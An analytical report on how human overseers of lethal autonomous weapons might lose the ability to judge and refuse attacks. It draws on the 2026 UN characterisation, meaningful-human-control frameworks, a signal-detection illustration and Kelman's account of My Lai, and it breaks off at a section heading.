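# How Human Overseers of Lethal Autonomous Weapons May Lose the Ability to Oversee

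## Autonomous weapons and the people who oversee them

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Diplomats and soldiers usually call these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), while campaigners usually call them killer robots. The news agency AFP reported in New Vision's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that countries already develop and use weapons that can select targets. One attraction of autonomous weapons is that they could keep fighting where an enemy has jammed the radio link to a human pilot, according to *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing by the US Congress's research staff at the Congressional Research Service.

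The usual answer to fears about these weapons is a human supervisor, and even governments that disagree about new restrictions support human control. At a UN meeting in September 2026, Austria, which wants a treaty, said that people must always keep control of autonomous weapons. Russia, which sees no convincing case for new restrictions, called human control an important element in keeping their use lawful, but wanted each state to choose the form of that control. Both statements are in the UN transcript of the meeting. Earlier in the year, several states had pressed for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

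All of this assumes that overseers stay fit to oversee. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who write on the ethics of war, argue that overseeing a system that kills can wear away a person's inclination to question it. They attribute this to the same three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman used in 1973 to explain how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. If they are right, human oversight becomes a weaker safeguard the more a person does it. How far this concern applies depends on the weapon and the job, because overseers do very different kinds of work. Here, "overseer" means anyone whose job includes judging whether a weapon or targeting system should be used, stopped or overruled.

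### Who picks the target and who fires

A human steers a remotely piloted drone, chooses its target and releases the missile, though the pilot may be on another continent. *Autonomous Armed Drones and the Challenges to Consensus* contrasts these aircraft with autonomous armed drones, which would decide whom to kill once someone had switched them on.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a human to approve. It does not fire weapons itself. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, cites Israel's reported use of such software in Gaza as an example. An ordinary crewed aircraft may carry out the strike, taking off after the software has finished its work.

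Some weapons fire by themselves while a person watches. A familiar example is an air-defence battery in automatic mode, which uses radar and computers to detect incoming missiles and shoots at them while a crew watches on a screen and can stop it. The crew does not have to approve each shot, and may not have time to if the missile is fast.

Finally, a weapon may fire after activation with nobody watching. The oldest example is the mine. *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (Al Qubaisi, 2025) counts mines among the autonomous weapons already in service. A mine's target selection is crude, since anything that steps on it sets it off. A more advanced example would be a drone that flies into a valley where communications are jammed and hunts for tanks there without a link to its operators. Not everyone accepts mines as autonomous weapons. The US Defense Department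 leaves them out of its policy on autonomy, and China warned other delegations in Geneva against a definition broad enough to include the passively triggered weapons that armies have had since the First World War.

Military writers classify human oversight of weapons by the person's place in relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. The Congressional Research Service sets out the American usage. A human is *in the loop* when the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. A human is *on the loop* when the weapon can engage targets by itself but a person can monitor and stop it. A human is *out of the loop* when the weapon, once activated, needs no further human input.

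The terms are useful shorthand for a person's position, but they indicate little about how much judgment that person exercises. A drone pilot who has followed one man for a week is in the loop, and so is an officer who glances at a machine's proposal and clicks to accept it. In American usage, a soldier who launches a "fire and forget" missile is also in the loop, because a human picked the target even though the missile finds its own way there. A supervisor on the loop whose radio link fails is out of the loop until the link is restored.

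### The characterisation of September 2026

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. They had no common description of the weapons until 4 September 2026, when the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report by consensus. New Vision put the number of countries at 128.

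Paragraph 25 of the report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari quotes and analyses this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Delegates preferred the word "characterisation" to "definition". The report also covers human control over such weapons, and it goes to the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 for endorsement. It is not a treaty, as France reminded delegates in the United Nations (2026) transcript of 3 September, and the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called paragraph 25 a working characterisation.

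Shortly before the adoption, the chair read out how the group understood the paragraph. The United Nations transcript of that reading comes from speech-recognition software and is not an official record, but it is clear enough on the main points. The words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them. A system's primary function and the purpose its manufacturer designed it for make no difference. Delegations had proposed such tests, but the group did not adopt them.

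Under a test of design purpose, a state could describe a weapon as built for human approval of every shot, fit it with a mode that skips the approval, and keep it outside the rules. Ireland had objected to the words "designed to" as a loophole. Under a test of capability, having that mode is enough to bring the weapon under the rules. The air-defence battery with a watching crew then seems to fall inside the characterisation too, because it can engage targets without the crew's intervention, even though they can intervene. A pure decision-support system stays outside, since software that only recommends cannot engage a target. SIPRI read the draft as excluding such systems, and the final wording gives no obvious reason to read it differently.

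But defining a weapon by its capability can make it less clear which components belong to it. Earlier drafts required the parts of a weapon system to be "functionally integrated", which Sari explains in EJIL: Talk! with the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station isn't part of the weapon. The adopted text requires only a combination "operating together". The chair told delegations that the meaning was the same, but Sari doubts it. In a network of sensors, analytical software and launchers, one node may spot a target today and another tomorrow, and a component might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it *could* send data to one. On that reading, targeting software that serves a human analyst could become part of an autonomous weapon when someone connects its output to a launcher, and the analyst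 might notice no change in their work.

### Choosing a target and describing one

Someone always tells an autonomous weapon what to look for. A handler might enter a type of tank, a stretch of road and a time limit. If that counted as human selection, hardly any weapon would be autonomous. So the group decided that a system can still fit the characterisation when a human sets the potential targets or their characteristics.

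Delegates spent much of their last week on an exception to the definition. A system does not count as an autonomous weapon when the personnel who plan, decide on or carry out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or a "specific group of targets". Germany's remarks in the United Nations (2026) transcript of 31 August indicate that the exception serves to exclude fire-and-forget weapons. As the chair explained it, personnel who identify a particular enemy formation and send the weapon against it have chosen a specific group. If they name a class, such as enemy armoured vehicles, and the system works out which objects in that class to attack, the system is choosing the targets and remains an autonomous weapon.

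Norway gave the best examples in the United Nations (2026) transcript of 1 September. As it understands the draft, one enemy vehicle with a known number plate is a specific target. A convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group, even though nobody has singled out each tank, because the tanks are together in one place at one time. Three identified combatants in different parts of the battlefield are not a specific group, and a weapon sent after all three would still count as autonomous. Being an enemy combatant does not make someone a member of a specific group either.

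Bangladesh, among others, wanted the text to read "a group of specific targets", which would have meant that a person had determined every individual target in the group. The chair kept "specific group of targets". Under that wording, a commander can choose a convoy without knowing what, or who, is in the fourth truck, and the weapon that attacks the convoy still falls outside the characterisation.

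Ireland, building on a point from Brazil, raised what looks like the harder problem, which is that the human's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. A convoy that was all tanks at dawn may have picked up an ambulance by noon. Brazil and others wanted the exception to depend on the circumstances of the engagement as well as the identity of the target. Singapore replied that people can anticipate those circumstances but cannot determine them in advance, because the weather changes and the enemy moves. Israel thought the whole addition was mistaken because, in its view, the critical judgement has already taken place once a human has determined the target. The understanding that the chair read out three days later covered who picks the target but did not mention time or distance.

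Somewhat oddly, the text includes a system because of what it can do, but makes the exception depend on how people use it on each occasion. The same missile could presumably be an autonomous weapon when its crew sends it to search an area for tanks, and an ordinary one when they send it against a tank they have already found. When the weapon counts as autonomous, the person who launches it is a *handler*, an overseer who prepares, activates and monitors the weapon but does not choose each target.

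### The American and Red Cross definitions

The US Defense Department's definition is the one most often quoted alongside the UN's. It appears in Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, and covers systems that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The department issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service in March 2026. In July 2026, Tan (2026) was still calling for an update in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The directive's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, closely resembles the exception that states agreed in Geneva.

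The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one with "autonomy in its critical functions", meaning that it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare*, the ICRC counts searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as part of selecting. Attacking includes damaging objects as well as harming people, so a weapon need not be lethal to meet the definition.

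The three definitions share the essential point that a machine picks the target and uses force on it. Only the UN text mentions loss of life, and delegations argued over those words to the end. Greece called lethality crucial, while Belgium feared that the wording would exclude weapons that do not inherently kill. The chair's reading makes this difference smaller than it looks. On that reading, a system that can kill counts whenever a military uses it, which would include a mission that destroys only an empty building.

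### The people who remain

No definition of an autonomous weapon removes people from the business of using it. It moves them to other points, mostly earlier ones.

The first overseers of an autonomous weapon are its designers, who decide which objects the sensors can tell apart, what the software treats as a match, and what the operator sees on the screen. The American directive requires engineers to build an interface "readily understandable to trained operators". Testers then try the weapon in realistic conditions, and they must test it again after any change to its operating state, such as one caused by machine learning. In the United States, three senior officials must approve a weapon covered by the directive before formal development, and three must approve it before it reaches the troops, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military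 need. These officials are overseers in the full sense, even if they never see a battlefield, because they can refuse a weapon.

A commander authorises the weapon's use, and American policy places much of its human judgement at this stage. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service explains as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, not manual control of it. Turkey similarly stated for the record in Geneva that the UN text's references to control should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase.

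The handler carries out the authorisation by entering the parameters, activating the weapon and, if there is a link, monitoring it. An armed force may also assign the monitoring to a separate person, who takes over a mission that someone else set up. Handlers differ from *operators*, who work the weapon directly or approve individual engagements. Drone pilots are operators, as are officers who accept or reject a decision-support system's proposals. The difference matters a great deal to the argument about decay, because an operator faces a decision with each target, however casually he or she may come to treat it, while a handler may face only one, at activation, unless something goes wrong and the handler notices.

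The last overseer is the reviewer, who examines the attack afterwards using logs, video and reports from the ground. The reviewer can find the error, assign responsibility and keep the weapon from being used again in the same state, but is too late to help the people the attack killed.

### The duties that the law places on them

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons whatever their degree of autonomy. Its duties fall on states and people, and software cannot bear them.

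Distinction, the most basic duty, requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct their attacks only at the military ones. The law also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, so a uniform alone does not make someone a lawful target.

Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. There is no formula for comparing the two, so someone has to weigh them using what they know before the attack. The answer can change for the same rocket launcher, for example when a nearby school lets out.

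Precautions are practical steps that help attackers meet the other two duties. Those who plan an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and warn civilians where circumstances allow. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

With a rifle, one person can fulfil most of these duties within a few seconds of firing. With an autonomous weapon, the commander and the handler must judge much of the situation when they activate it, before that situation exists, which is why Ireland's complaint about ageing assessments has legal weight. The American directive tries to contain the problem through design. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must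 break off or obtain further input from the operator. It can break off without human help, but asking for input helps only if the operator can still understand what the weapon has found and is willing to stop the attack.

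## What an overseer must be able to do

Governments support human control over weapons, but *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) finds that the required quality of that control remains unclear. This makes it hard to tell whether oversight has decayed, because identifying a loss requires an account of what the overseer could do before. Most such accounts come from a debate about "meaningful human control", the standard that human involvement in the use of force must be more than formal.

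### Article 36's proposal

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law and policy. In 2013 the UK government was assuring Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But an earlier doctrine note from its own defence ministry had said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its sensors was "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out the conflict. A promise of human control alone excludes almost nothing, because somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission.

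Article 36 called for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three requirements. Operators and planners need information about the target area, the reason for proposing a particular object as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's likely effects. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

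A person can take a positive action without exercising real control, however. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (Article 36, 2013) gives the example of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. That person is in the loop, since no attack begins without them. Article 36 (2016) later made it a basic premise that pressing a button on a computer's cue "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not control in any substantive sense. It also called for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and for a chance to intervene in time.

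The words "over individual attacks" matter as much as "meaningful" because the law requires a judgement about each attack. Article 36 feared that autonomy would stretch the idea of "an attack" until one approval covered a wide area and many hours. In equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer mission mean less control, much as Ireland later argued in Geneva. People soon began using the phrase without "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people might now mean control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack.

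Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, wanted a standard that would not condemn ordinary military practice. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) gives the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot may have only seconds and relies entirely on sensors and computers, yet in their view has meaningful control. They require an informed and conscious decision, enough information to judge that the attack is lawful, a properly tested weapon and a trained operator. The example is a good reason not to require that overseers see the target or think for a long time, but it depends heavily on training, because seconds may be enough for a pilot who knows what the radar can and cannot distinguish.

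*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes making the decision earlier, as in an advance care directive, where patients decide what doctors should do once they can no longer choose for themselves. Commanders could study a weapon's likely behaviour in simulations and authorise its actions in advance. This would give them time to deliberate about weapons that act too fast for anyone to follow, but it would not alert them to later changes, such as an ambulance joining a targeted convoy.

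### Sharkey's levels of control

Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, drew on research into how people supervise machines. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), he ranked five ways of dividing the work between people and machines.

| Level | Division of work | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal |
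| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses among them | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3, although many people would call compulsory human approval control. The reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. This argument relies on a distinction between slow, deliberate reasoning and fast, automatic reasoning, which suppresses doubt and fills gaps with a plausible story. For example, someone sees a man firing a rifle and takes him for a fighter, when a look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. Deliberate reasoning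 could correct the mistake, but it needs attention and memory, and stress disrupts it.

A short veto period makes this worse and also reverses the default, so the attack goes ahead unless someone objects. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) describe level 4 more generously, as a weapon whose human supervisor can override its choices and abort the attack. Their description fits both an air-defence crew and a handler with a working radio link.

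The levels describe who does what, which is only part of what makes oversight good or bad. An officer with an hour, independent intelligence and a single machine-selected target may deliberate better than one hurrying down a list. Sharkey partly concedes this when he warns that a ranked list tempts people to take the top entry. His closing conditions are more useful than the levels. They require full awareness of the target area, the ability to notice changes since planning, time to deliberate, a quick way to abort and "active cognitive participation in the attack". No commander has ever had full awareness, but the condition of active participation is important because it concerns what goes on in the overseer's mind, which a diagram of the loop leaves out.

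### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, puts more emphasis on the mind. It builds on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action in the morally relevant sense when the process that leads to it responds to reasons. They must be able both to recognise a strong reason for acting differently and to act on it. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may recognise that a person in the street needs help but be unable to go out.

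Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to people and machines working together. Their first condition, *tracking*, requires the whole system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts on the ground. Testing this means asking what the system would do if the facts were different. They give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, seemingly without error. It was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. For a weapon, the equivalent test is whether the whole system would detect children at the target and stop the attack.

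The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in the weapon's design or use to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon, the condition fails because no single person understands both. Tracing is meant to ensure that there are people "capable and motivated" to prevent the harm, not only someone to blame afterwards.

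On this account, careful planning could in principle be enough for meaningful control, without a human decision just before each attack. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can absorb all they would need to know, from the weapon's accuracy to the chance that an enemy has tampered with its software. Meaningful control also does not require a lawful aim. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is guilty for that reason. Someone can therefore have this kind of control, and be responsible for the attack, without being a good overseer.

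### Five conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their view, an overseer is morally responsible if they have the power to affect the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, and self-control. To be effective, the overseer also needs "fitting intentions", meaning that they want to do the job properly.

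Together, these accounts suggest a working definition. Oversight is meaningful when, across the situations the job is likely to bring, the overseer would refuse or stop an attack if there were good reason to, and that decision would take effect. This requires five conditions.

- *Information.* The overseer can find out what the target is, why the system proposed it, who is nearby and what the system tends to get wrong.
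- *Time.* There is enough of it to weigh the information before the choice lapses.
- *Power to intervene.* A refusal changes what happens. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. A superior who reversed every refusal would have the same effect.
- *Competence.* The overseer can use the information, which takes technical knowledge, some law and an eye for a scene that looks wrong.
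- *Willingness to refuse.* The overseer will act on a serious doubt even if it means delay, an angry superior or an enemy who gets away.

Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because they think it largely consists of knowing what to do and being able to do it. This report treats it separately because an overseer's competence can decline even when the screen shows the same information as before. Self-control, which includes staying attentive through a dull shift, supports both competence and willingness.

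Accountability is not on the list, although Article 36 requires it. Other people impose it on an overseer. Having to explain their decisions may make overseers more careful. But, as Sterz and colleagues point out, overseers who must file a report whenever they overrule the system may stop overruling it.

### Lacking the opportunity and lacking the capacity

The situation gives an overseer the *opportunity* to oversee by providing information, time and the power to intervene, while the overseer's own competence and willingness make up the *capacity* to do it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes overseers' capability to act from the feasibility of intervening, but it counts authority as part of a person's capability. Authority fits better with the situation here, because a commander can grant or withdraw it by an order without changing the person.

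The argument about erosion mainly concerns an overseer's capacity, while most proposals for control concern opportunity. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) recommends three kinds of measure: limiting the weapon's targets, area and running time, keeping civilians out of the surroundings, and letting the user supervise and intervene. An armed force could adopt all of these sensible measures and still have an overseer who no longer asks whether an attack is right, which is the problem that worries Renic and Schwarz.

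The distinction between capacity and opportunity also limits what counts as evidence for the argument. Bode finds that air-defence operators have little to do for long periods and then only seconds to decide, while working with systems too complex for them to follow. Even a fresh, conscientious officer might fail under these conditions. A natural test is to give overseers back their time, their information and a working stop button. If their judgement returns, they had lacked the opportunity, but if they still approve everything, they lack the capacity. Showing that they had lost that capacity would also require knowing how they performed earlier, because some may never have learned to judge.

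A situation that leaves overseers no real choice may also change the overseers themselves. In the drone-oversight experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the drone's crash, than participants who had one. This result concerns how people felt in an experiment and doesn't show a lasting change, but an overseer who spends months without a real choice could plausibly stop preparing to make one.

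### A simple measure of oversight

If a machine makes proposals and a person reviews them, a little arithmetic can show how much the review achieves. The figures below are only an illustration. Call the number of proposals *n*, the share of them that are wrong *e*, and the overseer's catch rate, which is the share of wrong proposals he or she rejects, *d*. The number of wrong proposals that pass is

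*n* × *e* × (1 − *d*).

If an overseer reviews 1,000 proposals, 10% of them wrong, and catches 60% of the wrong ones, the overseer would approve 40 wrong proposals (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 40). With a false-rejection rate of 5%, the overseer would also reject 45 of the 900 correct proposals.

Now suppose that both rates are 5%. The overseer rejects 5 wrong proposals and 45 correct ones, so 95 wrong ones pass. One in ten of the rejected proposals is wrong, the same share as among all the proposals. Someone who rejected every twentieth proposal without reading it would do as well on average. The overseer is no longer distinguishing wrong proposals from correct ones, although 50 rejections might look like diligence in a monthly report.

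Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose studying overseers with signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing an error. One is low *sensitivity*, which means that good and bad proposals look alike to the overseer. The other is a high *criterion*, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) explains as the amount of evidence someone requires before rejecting. An overseer with a high criterion may see that something is wrong and let it pass anyway. Using the standard form of the theory, we can add an overseer who is as sensitive as the one who catches 60% of errors but demands much stronger evidence before refusing.

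| Overseer | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Wrong proposals passed | Correct proposals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees errors and acts on them | 60% | 5% | 40 | 45 |
| Sees errors but is reluctant to refuse | 25% | 0.5% | 75 | about 5 |
| Cannot tell right from wrong | 5% | 5% | 95 | 45 |

Sensitivity corresponds roughly to competence and the criterion to willingness, though an overseer might also demand more evidence before intervening because a missed target would endanger other soldiers. The table shows why a single accuracy score is a poor guide. The reluctant overseer makes about 80 mistakes in total, compared with 85 for the one who acts on errors, but lets nearly twice as many wrong attacks go ahead. Benk (2026) also warns that demanding more evidence can delay critical interventions.

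The 60% is also uncertain. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) collects evidence that even people with real discretion judge algorithms' output badly, discounting accurate recommendations and relying on inaccurate ones.

The bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as "wrong". If a system correctly identifies a rocket launcher beside a full school and the overseer refuses the attack, a score based only on identification counts the refusal as a false rejection. The same difficulty arises with lawful targets. A soldier asleep far from the fighting may be a legitimate target whom a decent officer would spare because killing him achieves nothing. Langer and colleagues face a similar problem when they apply the theory to unfair decisions, because someone must first choose a standard of fairness. With targets, the people choosing the standard may be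 the same people whose habits are in question.

The measure also counts all errors equally, whether the wrong target is an empty truck or an apartment block. It can be calculated only for targets that are proposed to the handler. If a handler activates a weapon once and never sees the targets it then selects, there is no catch rate for those targets.

### The overseer who approves everything

Finally, suppose that all 1,000 of the machine's proposals are accurate, lawful and justified, and the overseer approves every one. The catch rate is undefined, since there were no errors to catch, and the false-rejection rate is zero. An overseer who approved every proposal without checking it would have the same record.

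By the definition above, an overseer who approves every proposal can still be exercising meaningful oversight, provided they would have refused a bad one. The same test applies to the software in the example of the husky in the snow. An officer who approves each target only after checking that other intelligence supports it is overseeing the system. An officer who approves because the screen shows "confirmed" would also have approved a bus full of civilians under that label, so they are not overseeing the system even if no such bus ever appears. The ability to refuse bad proposals is also a matter of degree, since an overseer might notice a marked hospital but miss a wedding party.

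People have good reason to stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. Sterz and colleagues cite work by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey on "learned carelessness", in which people grow less vigilant after a long period without bad consequences. An overseer could therefore lose the ability to catch a bad target between January and December, with an identical record of approvals in both months. Only a bad proposal would reveal the change, and if it came in battle instead of an exercise, the overseer's failure to catch it could kill the people at the target.

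## Kelman's theory of how restraint against killing is lost

Herbert Kelman's account of how people stop asking whether a killing is right began with a massacre that American infantrymen carried out mostly with rifles. He set out the account in a 1973 article, "Violence without Moral Restraint", and restated it with the sociologist V. Lee Hamilton in *Crimes of Obedience* (Kelman and Hamilton, 1989), a book about illegal or immoral acts that people commit because an authority wants them to.

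### The massacre at My Lai

On 16 March 1968 Charlie Company, an American infantry unit, landed by helicopter near a South Vietnamese hamlet the soldiers knew as My Lai 4. Their commanders expected a battle with the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas, and had said the civilians would be at market by then. But the soldiers found old men, women and children, who did not resist. The army reported 128 Viet Cong dead and three captured weapons. Later unofficial counts of the dead were as high as 500, according to *The My Lai Massacre*, the opening chapter of Kelman and Hamilton's book.

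Nobody seems to have put the orders in writing. The officer who planned the operation implied that his men should destroy the village, but did not tell them what to do with any civilians they found. Whether anyone above Lieutenant William Calley ordered the killing of the inhabitants remains in dispute, but Calley certainly did. He told a private, Paul Meadlo, that Meadlo knew what to do with a group of villagers. Some minutes later Calley came back, asked why they weren't dead, and started shooting. Meadlo cried as he joined in. Another private, James Dursi, refused to fire. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed to rescue some of the villagers and ordered his crew to shoot the American soldiers if they fired on the villagers.

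At his court-martial, Calley said he had followed orders. The judge told the jury that obedience excuses a soldier unless a person of ordinary sense would have known the order was unlawful. The jury, all combat veterans, convicted him of murdering at least 22 people, and he was the only person to serve time for the massacre. His life sentence was reduced to ten years, and he spent about three of them confined to his apartment.

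### From motives to inhibitions

Kelman treated My Lai as a *sanctioned massacre*, in which soldiers or paramilitaries kill defenceless, unresisting civilians during a campaign that their authorities have approved. The killing is indiscriminate and often systematic. It usually belongs to a wider policy that either aims to destroy a category of people or accepts their destruction as a means to something else. Kelman and Hamilton placed the Holocaust under the first kind of policy and My Lai under the second, because they found no proof that the United States meant to exterminate the Vietnamese but thought its strategy treated villagers as expendable.

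To explain such killing, Kelman and Hamilton ask what weakens the inhibitions that normally stop people from killing. They consider several motives that might overcome ordinary morality and find them all insufficient. Most of the killers were not sadists, and the Nazis even tried to weed out men who enjoyed the work. Many organisers felt no passionate hatred. Hatred does help to mark out a group as a suitable victim, and rage often accompanies the killing, but Kelman and Hamilton regard the rage mainly as a result of the violence and as a way for the killers to explain to themselves what they are doing.

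Their treatment of anger is not entirely convincing. They themselves report that Charlie Company had been losing men to mines and booby traps for weeks, and that its captain gave the orders for My Lai at the end of a funeral for a sergeant killed that way. Many of the men wanted revenge before they boarded the helicopters. Anger probably helps explain what these troops did on arrival, though it may not explain why a government sends troops to clear villages.

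### The three processes

*Authorisation* defines a situation as one that relieves people of "the responsibility to make personal moral choices". An explicit order can do this, but so can encouragement, tacit approval or a record of never punishing such acts. A different morality then takes over, in which a good soldier obeys. Because people feel they had no choice, they feel little responsibility for the result. Calley testified that he had learned to assume all orders were legal and, if he doubted one, to carry it out first and complain afterwards.

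*Routinisation* organises the action so that there is "no opportunity for raising moral questions". It breaks each person's job into small, regular steps, which leaves fewer decisions to make and draws attention to the details of the work instead of its meaning. It also divides the task among offices where nobody expects to consider the moral side. Euphemisms also help keep moral questions from arising. The SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the death camps, had rules for describing murder as "evacuation" or "special treatment", and American officials spoke of "pacification". Kelman and Hamilton think that routinisation works best on people who act at a distance, at desks or in the cockpits of bombers.

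*Dehumanisation* changes how people see their victims and themselves, until it is "neither necessary nor possible" to regard the relationship between them in moral terms. Kelman held that we see people as fully human when we grant them identity and community. Identity means being a distinct individual who makes choices and is entitled to live their own life. Community means belonging to a network of people who care for one another and respect one another's rights. Using a label such as "gook" takes away both. Calley told the court that he had not thought in terms of men, women and children, because "they were all classified the same". The subtitle of the 1973 article refers to the dehumanisation of both "victims and victimizers", because people who become mere extensions of an authority also lose some of their standing as agents.

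Each process makes the others easier. Authorisation gets people involved before they have really decided anything, and they then have reasons to continue. A clerk who might have refused to join a criminal enterprise may now need to believe that it is not criminal. When every office processes its papers as usual, each takes the others' routine as a sign that the work must be legitimate. Kelman and Hamilton write that dehumanisation "feeds on itself". People who handle victims as entries in a report come to see them as numbers, while people who watch the suffering directly look for a reason why the victims deserve it.

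The American "body count" in Vietnam combined authorization, routinization and dehumanization. Commanders measured success by the number of enemy dead, so soldiers knew their superiors wanted kills. Killing became a figure in a daily report. And because the military commonly counted any Vietnamese person it killed as Viet Cong, the figure did not distinguish civilians from guerrillas.

My Lai illustrates authorisation better than routinisation, because the shooting lasted one morning and several of the men found it unbearable. Kelman and Hamilton's stronger examples of routine come from bureaucracies. In *The Social Psychology of Authority* (Tyler, 1990), a review of their book, the psychologist Tom Tyler complains that they say very little about how routinisation and dehumanisation operate. Most of their research concerned authorisation.

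### What Americans said about Calley

Within weeks of the verdict in 1971, Kelman and Hamilton surveyed a national sample of 990 American adults. About two-thirds thought most people would shoot the inhabitants of a village, including old men, women and children, if ordered to, according to Time's *Malaise and My Lai*. Half said they would do it themselves, according to Isenman's 1990 review, also called *Crimes of Obedience*. Respondents thought by more than five to three that the army should not have tried Calley.

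Kelman and Hamilton sorted the answers into three patterns, which Tyler summarises. "Consistent shooters" thought they and most others would obey, and tended to hold that people acting under orders are not responsible for their actions. "Consistent refusers" expected everyone to refuse, because they believed no order could justify killing civilians. "Deviant refusers" thought most people would shoot but they themselves would not, and they spoke more of their own revulsion than of any principle. Education was the best predictor of the answers, and more educated respondents were more likely to say they would refuse.

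Some people who disapproved of the trial did not approve of the killing. In a separate telephone poll of 522 adults, which Digital History reproduces, 56% objected to the verdict because others shared the responsibility, and only 15% because they thought no crime had occurred. Many Americans therefore seem to have wanted others to be tried too.

In a second survey, conducted in the Boston area in 1976, most respondents supported the trial and favored refusing to shoot. Isenman interprets the difference as a shift in public attitudes, but some of it may be due to sampling only the Boston area instead of the whole United States.

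Kelman and Hamilton used these surveys to develop the idea of three orientations to authority. People with a *rule orientation* obey to stay out of trouble. People with a *role orientation* obey because they see it as their duty as soldiers, employees or citizens. People with a *value orientation* judge an order by their own principles and are readier to refuse it. Everyone has some of each. The orientations might explain why Dursi refused when Meadlo fired, but the evidence for them is modest. Rule and role orientations were associated with denying responsibility, but the link between a value orientation and accepting responsibility was not statistically significant, and the model explained little of the variation in people's views. A survey also couldn't show what people would do if they were holding a rifle and an officer was shouting at them. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which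 the next section describes, give reason to doubt that people's values predict their behaviour well.

Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty American troops in June 2025, according to OpenVoiceNews' *U.S. Troops Navigate Duty Amid Illegal Orders* (2025). When the researchers asked first about an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69% said they would obey. ExpertFile's *4 out of 5 US Troops Surveyed Understand the Duty to Disobey* reports that the figure was 56% when the researchers first invited comments on the duty to disobey unlawful orders. These are answers to a hypothetical question, but they fit Kelman's idea that, when an act is authorised, some people obey because the moral question has not come up.

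### Arendt and Bandura

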